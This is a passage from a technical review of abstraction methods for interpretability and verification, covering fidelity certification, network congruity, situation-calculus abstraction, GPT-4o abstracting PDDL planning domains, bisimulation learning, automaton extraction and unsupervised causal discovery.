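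In the most efficient version, a program makes a separate series of bets against each possible value of the true average as the results arrive. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair, and the chance that they ever multiply the starting money by 20 is at most 5%. The program can therefore discard a value as soon as the bets against it have multiplied the starting money by 20.

Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, reduced by keeping only 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each swap, every retained unit had a fixed chance of being replaced. When that chance was 0.1, the best reduced network agreed with the original in 99% of tests. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify agreement of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler bounds. When the chance was 0.5, agreement fell to 69%. A fidelity score therefore means little unless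 the researcher also reports which interventions it covers.

Asiaee studied GPT-2 Small on the same kind of sentence about giving that Sutter and colleagues used with Pythia. Copying the states of three attention heads from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt restored about 96% of the model's preference for the right name. After 840 tests, the method could certify that the average restoration was at least 95%.

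A certificate makes the score more trustworthy but doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. A map that makes Llama add 7 when it carries could also get a certificate. Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a causal quantity and identifying the causal structure, and the method addresses only estimation.

### Comparing networks by degree

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way, which can be answerable even if nobody can say how they work. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, computing *a* + *b* first and computing *a* + *c* first are different explanations, even though both fit the network that adds all three numbers at once. A network that stores only *a* + *b* and *c*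 fits only the first explanation.

Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use a sample. They create variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal states into another's. If two networks work the same way, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second. Their score, congruity, is 1 if the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure and 0 if every variant is closer to the network it came from.

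The congruity score was tested on six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. Each algorithm had 100 transformers built for it, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score can show that two methods are partly alike.

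They also compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences about giving. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that models in the same family use the same mechanism and that the two families differ. If such results hold up, a researcher could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8b, for example, appear to solve this task in the same way.

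The method doesn't require researchers to guess an algorithm, but it still depends on how networks encode information. It compares states through linear transformations, so it may treat two networks that use the same algorithm as different if one encodes its variables non-linearly. To create the variants, researchers also have to know which parts of each network don't matter for the task. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier studies of the same sentences.

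## How abstractions are found

Researchers had to think of an algorithm before they could test whether a neural network follows it. People also wrote most of the other high-level models described so far. Counterexample-guided refinement builds its own model, but only to answer one question, and Belle's guess-and-test search has infinitely many guesses to try. Newer methods automate more of this work. They differ in what a person has to supply and in whether the result comes with a proof.

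### An engineer working with a checker

In 2026, Banihashemi and colleagues published a method that builds a high-level theory in small steps. At each step, an engineer proposes new actions with their low-level programs and new fluents with their low-level formulas, and lists the old actions and fluents to drop. If these translations can support a sound abstraction, the method generates the new axioms. If they can't, it rejects the step and returns an explanation. Soundness and completeness carry over from one step to the next, so a series of sound steps produces a sound abstraction of the original theory.

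In one example, booking a hotel room through a travel-booking system takes three actions. The customer selects a room, applies a reward if they belong to the hotel's reward plan, and pays. An engineer wants to replace these three actions with one, "book hotel room".

To find out when the new action is possible, the method uses regression. This means working backwards through the program, turning a condition on the end into a condition on the start:

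| Point in the program | What must be true there for the rest to succeed |
|---|---|
| before paying | the customer has selected the room and has a way to pay |
| before the reward | the same |
| before selecting | the room is available and the customer has a way to pay |

The second row adds nothing to the first because applying a reward requires only a plan, which the program has just checked, and a selected room. The third row replaces "has selected the room" with the condition for selecting the room, because selecting the room makes the statement true. This row is the precondition of the new action.

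The method also uses regression to find the effects, working out under what conditions the program makes each fluent true or false. After "book hotel room", the room is selected, paid for and no longer available, and a customer with a reward plan has 100 more points. (As printed, one axiom gives the points balance its old and new values at once, but the intended version is clear.) Because the axioms come from the program, they pass the three soundness checks automatically, and the new theory is also complete.

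Next, the engineer replaces "selected" and "paid" with a single fluent, "booked". Adding a fluent is always safe, but dropping one is safe only if the remaining fluents determine which actions are possible and what those actions do. The bell model failed a similar test because "silent" didn't determine what came next. Here, dropping "selected" and "paid" is safe because no remaining precondition or effect depends on either one.

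The result is sound but not complete. The original theory includes the fact that the customer, Mary, has not paid for any room. The printed high-level theory drops this fact without adding that she has booked no room, so it leaves open whether she has already booked one.

The engineer then tries to replace the points balance with a fluent called "has reward benefit", which is true if the customer has a plan and at least 100 points. This works if points only accumulate and balances are never negative. But suppose the system also has an action that redeems 100 points. Two customers with 100 and 200 points both have the benefit, but after redeeming, only the second still has enough points to keep it. The method rejects the step because the effect of redeeming depends on a number that the high-level theory no longer contains.

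Adding a fluent for "at least 200 points" would create the same problem again, because its value after redeeming depends on whether the customer had at least 300. The simplest repair is to keep the customer's points balance in the abstraction.

So far the method covers only programs without loops or free choices, which excludes "pick a road and take it" from the delivery example. Banihashemi and colleagues have also not yet built the tool they describe for running the checks. It would use an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist.

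### Forgetting

Dropping a fluent is a case of forgetting, an operation that George Boole first considered in 1854. Forgetting a symbol produces a weaker theory that implies exactly the same statements as the original, among those that don't use the symbol. Suppose a theory contains "if it rains, the road is wet" and "if the road is wet, braking takes longer". Forgetting "the road is wet" leaves "if it rains, braking takes longer".

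A yes-or-no statement can be removed from a theory by replacing it with "true" in one copy of the theory and "false" in another, then joining the two copies with "or". In the example, the first replacement leaves "braking takes longer" and the second leaves "it does not rain". Joined with "or", they are equivalent to the rule that if it rains, braking takes longer.

Relations between objects are harder to forget. Suppose a theory requires that exactly one of any two neighbouring rooms is red. Forgetting "red" leaves the statement that the rooms can be coloured this way. This is a second-order statement because it concerns the existence of a set of rooms, not of a single room. Ordinary theorem provers work with first-order formulas, which here refer only to individual rooms, and no such formula is equivalent to the statement.

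Kailun Luo and others showed in 2020 that, under suitable conditions, forgetting low-level actions and fluents yields a sound and complete abstraction. In principle, one can therefore compute the high-level theory from a low-level theory and a mapping, but the result may be in second-order logic and hard to use.

*A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by restricting the mapping so severely that forgetting can be done by replacing phrases. Each high-level fluent must translate either to the statement that some object meets a condition or to the number of objects that do. Each high-level action must translate to a single low-level action on objects that meet a stated condition.

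Their example is a table with a gripper and a finite number of blocks, at least one of them stacked above a block called C. The high-level theory has two fluents and two actions:

| High-level term | Low-level translation |
|---|---|
| Holding | there is a block in the gripper |
| Num | the number of blocks above C |
| PickAboveC | choose a block above C and lift it off the block beneath |
| Putdown | put a block from the gripper on the table |

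The method first classifies how each action affects each fluent. An action must always make a yes-or-no fluent true, always make it false, or never change it. It must always raise a numeric fluent by one, always lower it by one, or never change it. For example, PickAboveC makes Holding true and lowers Num by one, while Putdown makes Holding false and doesn't change Num. The successor state axioms follow directly from these effects.

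Preconditions take one more step. The gripper can lift a block only if it is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Every finite stack has a top, so if there is any block above C, there is one with nothing on it. The low-level condition for PickAboveC therefore reduces to "there is a block above C and no block in the gripper". Replacing each phrase with its high-level counterpart gives "Num > 0 and not Holding". (The last formula in the worked example omits the "not", but the theory printed earlier in the paper includes it.)

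If the mapping meets all six of the method's restrictions, the high-level theory is sound and complete. One restriction is that different high-level fluents must translate to formulas that share no low-level fluents. Another is that the initial facts and preconditions must reduce to statements about whether objects of the listed kinds exist. The second restriction excludes a theory in which exactly three blocks start above C, even though this is easy to write at the high level as "Num = 3".

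The method can't handle "book hotel room" either, because the booking takes more than one low-level action. The incremental method allows several actions but can't handle PickAboveC, where the agent chooses a block. Neither method covers the routes in the delivery example, which involve both several actions and a choice. Fang and colleagues have not yet implemented their method, and four of the six restrictions still need an automatic test.

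### Asking a language model

Both methods depend on an engineer to choose the high-level terms. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* tests whether GPT-4o can choose them from a purpose stated in ordinary English, such as abstracting over the booking of various kinds of transport and accommodation. The model also receives a short description of the domain, and a low-level domain and problem written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. It must then write a high-level domain and problem in PDDL.

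The prompts instruct GPT-4o to act as a PDDL expert and to abstract the domain first, then the problem. Most include a complete worked example from another subject. VAL then checks the syntax of the output, and the planner Fast Downward tries to find a plan. Finally, human experts compare the domain with one an engineer had written.

The experts are needed because there can be several right ways to group the actions. If the low-level actions are washing, chopping, marinating and grilling, and the high-level ones are "prepare" and "cook", marinating could belong to either.

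GPT-4o attempted each of 35 new benchmarks five times. The experts scored how well it made the required changes and how well it left everything else alone. Averaged over the benchmarks of each kind, the scores were:

| What to abstract | Example | Benchmarks | Required changes | The rest left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a parameter | ignore a hotel room's view | 10 | over 99% | over 99% |
| alternative actions | a hotel or an Airbnb becomes accommodation | 8 | 97% | 96% |
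| a sequence of actions | entering a username and a password becomes logging in | 11 | 80% | 91% |
| alternative sequences | preparing and giving a lecture, on campus or online, becomes teaching | 6 | 61% | 97% |

A worked example helped with alternative actions, where the score for required changes was 91% without one. Parameters needed no worked example.

GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at merging the related fluents. In the third group it usually found the right actions but kept too many separate predicates for the intermediate steps. In the fourth it often wrote preconditions with "or", which the prompt had forbidden, instead of creating one new predicate to cover both cases. It sometimes merged too much. For a robot that collects food from a restaurant and takes it to a client, it produced one action where the experts expected two, though a more specific description of the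 purpose can fix this. The reasons it gave sometimes didn't match the domain it had written.

GPT-4o is an old model, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The more lasting problem is that the checks don't establish soundness. Fast Downward can show that the high-level problem has a plan, but not that the plan works at the low level. Proving that requires a refinement mapping, which GPT-4o wasn't asked to produce.

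### Learning from samples, then proving

The partition refinement algorithm needs a list of all the states, which is impossible for a program whose variables can be any whole number. In *Bisimulation Learning*, Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024) instead guess a grouping from a sample of states, then try to prove that it works for every state. They look for a stutter bisimulation, which ignores how many steps the system spends in a group. The method works only for deterministic systems and needs the system's transition rule and labels.

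One example is a program that takes two whole numbers and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. From (12, 8) it goes to (4, 8), then to (4, 4), and stops. From (−1, −2) it goes to (1, −2), then to (3, −2), and never stops. Each state is labelled "finished" or "not finished", and a correct model has to separate the unfinished states that will finish from those that won't.

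A candidate has three parts. The first is a decision tree, which sorts states into groups by simple tests such as "is *x* greater than 0?". The second assigns each group a next group, which may be the group itself if the system stays there for ever. The third is a ranking function for each group, which gives each of its states a whole number from 0 upwards. If a group's next group is a different one, the successor of every state in the group must either be in that next group or be in the same group with a lower rank. Ranks can't fall for ever, so the system must eventually reach the next group.

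Candidates come from a loop between two SMT solvers:

1. The learner finds numbers for the tree and the ranking functions that satisfy the conditions on all the sampled states.
2. The verifier looks for any state, sampled or not, that violates the conditions.
3. If it finds one, that state joins the sample and the learner tries again. If no tree of the current size fits the sample, the tree gets another layer.
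4. If no such state exists, the grouping is a stutter bisimulation.

Suppose the learner puts all unfinished states in one group that leads to "finished", with *x* + *y* as the rank. This works for (12, 8), whose rank falls from 20 to 12. But it fails for (−1, −2), whose rank starts at −3, which isn't allowed, and then rises. The final model has three groups: the finished states, the unfinished states in which both numbers are positive, and all other unfinished states. The tree shows exactly which inputs make the program run forever.

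Abate and colleagues compared their method with established tools. On the largest version of a clock synchronization protocol, with 250 million states, learning took 1.6 seconds on average. The model checker nuXmv, using the faster of two techniques, took 193 seconds to prove that the clocks stay close together. It reached the 500-second time limit without determining whether they keep returning to the same value. Both questions can be answered from the learned model. With only 250 states, nuXmv was slightly faster than learning.

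They also tried 12 programs that may or may not stop. Learning took less than a second on average for 11 of them and 4.2 seconds for the other. Two specialist tools took similar times on many of the programs but reached no answer on several. These tools determine only whether a program stops on every permitted input, while the learned model separates the inputs on which the program stops from the rest.

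The benchmarks suit the method because their systems keep the same label for long periods. On other systems, the method can run forever. Suppose a counter starts at any whole number and counts down to 0, with the labels "even", "odd" and "zero". From 5, an observer sees odd, even, odd, even, odd, zero. The observer can work out the starting number by counting the label changes, so every state needs its own group and no finite bisimulation exists.

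### When there is no model to check against

The verifier requires the exact rule by which the system moves, so engineers who can only run a system need another kind of guarantee. *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2024) builds a model of a deterministic system with unknown dynamics by recording runs from random starting states. Each high-level state is a short history of recent inputs and outputs.

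The bell shows why histories help. Its last three outputs determine the next one, since it rings after three silences and stays silent after any other possible history. A model whose states are these three-output histories is therefore exact. Shorter histories aren't enough, because knowing only that the last one or two outputs were silent doesn't determine whether the bell rings next.

A model built from recorded runs may miss rare behaviour. The guarantee is therefore "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with a confidence chosen in advance, a new random run has a probability of at most ε of showing behaviour missing from the model. The bound ε depends on how many runs the engineers recorded and on the smallest number of those runs that would have produced the same model.

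This guarantee covers only runs as long as the recorded ones. The bound doesn't apply to longer runs made by chaining together sampled single steps, because the steps of a longer run are not independent samples. Coppola and colleagues extend the guarantee to longer runs if something is known about the dynamics, such as a limit on how quickly nearby states can move apart.

Some methods for neural networks also learn from runs. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav studied networks that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. They looked for a finite automaton that gives the same answers as the network. A finite automaton is a small set of states, with one arrow leaving each state for each symbol. For a network that accepts strings with an even number of 1s, two states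 are enough.

Weiss and her colleagues used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It needs answers to two kinds of question: whether the network accepts a given string, and whether a proposed automaton is correct for all strings. Running the network answers the first. To approximate an answer to the second, they grouped the network's internal states and compared the automaton with the grouped model. When the two gave different results for a string, they ran the network on it. Either the automaton was wrong and L* corrected it, or the grouping was too coarse and they split a group.

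The automaton is finished when it agrees with the grouped model, but this doesn't prove that it agrees with the network. The search is still useful for finding errors, and it turned up strings that networks with perfect test scores misclassified.

If a network gives probabilities for the next symbol, a researcher can try to extract a model with probabilities on its arrows, much as Topin and Veloso did for agents. For a language model, the main obstacle is size. A model that reads at most a fixed number of word fragments and picks the next one at random from its predicted probabilities is already a Markov chain whose states are all the texts it can read. With 50,000 possible fragments and a window of ten, there are about 10⁴⁷ such texts. A readable chain would have to merge them into a small number of groups, and lumpability requires all texts in a group to have the same probabilities of leading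 to each group. A small chain is therefore more plausible for a narrow task than for everything a language model does.

### Finding causal variables without a hypothesis

Feucht and colleagues could propose two algorithms for adding months because people know how to do it, but nobody can propose algorithms for a network that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) therefore try to learn the high-level causal model from low-level measurements alone.

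This requires an assumption about the system, in this case that low-level variables affect one another through a small number of hidden factors. If 100 neurons each affect the same 100 later neurons, a graph of the direct effects needs 10,000 arrows, but a graph with a single hidden factor between the two groups needs only 200.

To express this in mathematics, let *A* be a table of zeros and ones in which *A*ᵢⱼ = 1 if variable *i* directly affects variable *j*. Let *Q*ᵢₖ = 1 if variable *i* feeds into factor *k*, and *R*ⱼₖ = 1 if factor *k* feeds into variable *j*. The assumption is that

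*A*ᵢⱼ = 1 exactly when *Q*ᵢₖ = *R*ⱼₖ = 1 for some factor *k*,

with fewer factors than variables. Each variable must also depend on earlier variables only through the values of the factors.

The high-level model comes from leaving out the variables between factors. Suppose one neuron computes the first factor, *Z*₁, another computes 2*Z*₁, and the second factor, *Z*₂, is the sum of these two neurons. Then *Z*₂ = 3*Z*₁. Changing the second neuron to compute 5*Z*₁ changes the high-level rule to *Z*₂ = 6*Z*₁. Saulus and colleagues prove that a model built this way is a uniform transformation of the low-level one, so the two match for every distribution over contexts.

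The factors are hidden, however, and different sets of factors might explain the same arrows. To rule this out, the paper adds an anchor assumption, which says roughly that each factor has at least one low-level variable that feeds into it alone, and at least one that it alone feeds into. Nobody has to know in advance which variables these are. Under the paper's assumptions, the data determine the factors up to simple changes such as relabelling their values.

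To find the factors, Saulus and colleagues adapt a 2022 method for learning causal graphs. They search by minimizing a differentiable objective, a score that a computer can lower through small adjustments, as in training a neural network. They test the theory on simulated systems with known answers and also apply it to a network trained on arithmetic, where they assess the result only qualitatively.

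The theorems apply to systems that have this structure, and fitting a graph to measurements doesn't prove that a trained network has it. The learned factors are also unlabeled, so a researcher has to work out what each one represents, and could then test that interpretation with interchange interventions.

### Who chooses the vocabulary

| Method | Who or what chooses the high-level terms | Support for the result |
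|---|---|---|
| incremental method | an engineer | proof of soundness, and sometimes of completeness |
| syntactic method | an engineer, within narrow limits | proof of soundness and completeness |
| language model | the language model, given a purpose | expert judgement, a syntax check and a planner |
| bisimulation learning | an engineer chooses the labels, and a solver finds the groups | proof for every state |
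| random exploration | an engineer chooses the outputs, and recorded histories become the states | a statistical bound for random runs |
| automaton extraction | the learning algorithm | tests on strings |
| unsupervised causal discovery | the fitting procedure, which finds unnamed factors | fit to data, with a proof only for systems that meet the assumptions |

Every proof in the table requires an exact low-level model, but the proposed abstraction can come from an unreliable source. Bisimulation learning, for example, starts from guesses, and the verifier discards the wrong ones. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest using language models in the same way, to propose fluents and mappings that a logical checker then accepts or rejects. The checker would catch an action with the wrong precondition, but it would not detect that a sound theory leaves out something its user wants to ask about, such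 as how many reward points Mary has left.
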